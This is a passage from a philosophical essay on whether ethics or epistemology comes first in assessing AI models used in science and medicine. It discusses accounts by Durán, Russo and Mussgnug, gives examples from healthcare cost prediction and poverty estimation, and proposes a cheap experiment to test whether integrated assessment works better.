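Finally, moral facts about a model's makers can be evidence of its reliability, as in the example of the 100 models. A purist has no reason to object, because if careless companies tend to make bad models, a company's carelessness is evidence that its model is bad, just as rust is evidence that a bridge is weak.

The map of six concerns doesn't depend on any of these routes and is compatible with all four. Durán and Jongsma's account doesn't depend on them either, since it holds that values matter mainly when people decide how to act. They could accept that values affect the content of some claims, the choice of data and the evidence of reliability. Only the disputed version of the threshold route threatens their view that epistemology comes first. If the stakes help to determine whether a belief is justified, nobody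 can finish the epistemology before starting on the ethics. That version also threatens Babushkina's view, because it makes epistemic norms depend partly on moral ones.

Pozzi and Durán need only the first route for their example, because the patient's values are part of what "overall best" means. To show that ethics also regulates what the doctor may believe about the tumour, they would need the threshold route and a different example, in which the doctor needs more evidence because a mistake would be worse.

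Russo and colleagues rely most on the choice of question and data, which designers control, and on moral evidence of reliability, which laypeople can use. Their early draft also draws on inductive risk, but they could give up the claim that stakes affect justification and keep most of their framework.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it sounds, because one field can come before the other even if both are equally important. In the American case, ethics had to come first, because someone should have asked whether cost was the right thing to predict. Whether the program predicted costs accurately was then an epistemic question, and what hospitals should do with the predictions was again an ethical one. An ethicist who is consulted only at the last stage can't fix a badly chosen target by adjusting the threshold.

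### Doubts about any single framework

Mussgnug and colleagues sympathise with these attempts to connect the two fields but don't offer a framework of their own. They say that ethical and epistemic considerations about AI in science depend so much on the setting that there is "no blueprint" for combining them. They borrow the image of a tangle from Nancy Cartwright and her co-authors. On this view, a scientific result is reliable for a given purpose when many methods, instruments, findings and institutions support and constrain each other, so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them.

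Mussgnug and colleagues give the example of using AI to estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone records. Researchers admit that phone records can reveal where people go and whom they know, but argue that better-targeted aid outweighs the loss of privacy. Mussgnug and colleagues answer that governments and charities have rarely used the predictions, and that where they did, the predictions were not much better than giving aid to certain categories of people. The moral defence therefore depends on a claim about accuracy that looks weak. The people in the data also have little say in how researchers build the models. This is unfair to them, and it also harms the research because fewer people are in a position to notice a false assumption.

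Their rule of thumb is that epistemically better AI is often ethically better, and that in the long run the reverse is often true. One exception is a model that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs, which would become more dangerous as it became more accurate, since a hostile government could use it.

The lack of a blueprint is less of a problem for Russo and colleagues than it may seem, because critical questions give a hospital a place to start without prescribing the answers. But the hospital still needs a way to decide what to do when the answers conflict, for instance when the data scientist finds a model accurate and a panel of patients finds its use unfair. Neither a list of questions nor the claim that ethics and epistemology are equally important provides one.

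There is still very little evidence that an integrated assessment works better in practice than separate ones. The initiative at the University of Twente aims to develop theory and bring together researchers from different fields. *A reflexive artificial intelligence governance for transformative change in sustainability* only proposes that institutions bring experts, developers and affected people together to examine a model's assumptions. The baricitinib case is mildly encouraging, because criticism from outside the team gave doctors a better idea of which patients the drug might endanger. But the critics were scientists, so the case is little evidence of whether laypeople would improve an assessment.

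Researchers could test this fairly cheaply with old models whose faults have since come to light. They could give some hospital purchasing committees only the technical documents available at the time. Other committees would also get the critical questions, information about the makers' incentives and a few patients to consult. If the second group rejected more of the faulty models without rejecting more of the good ones, that would be evidence for the integrated approach.
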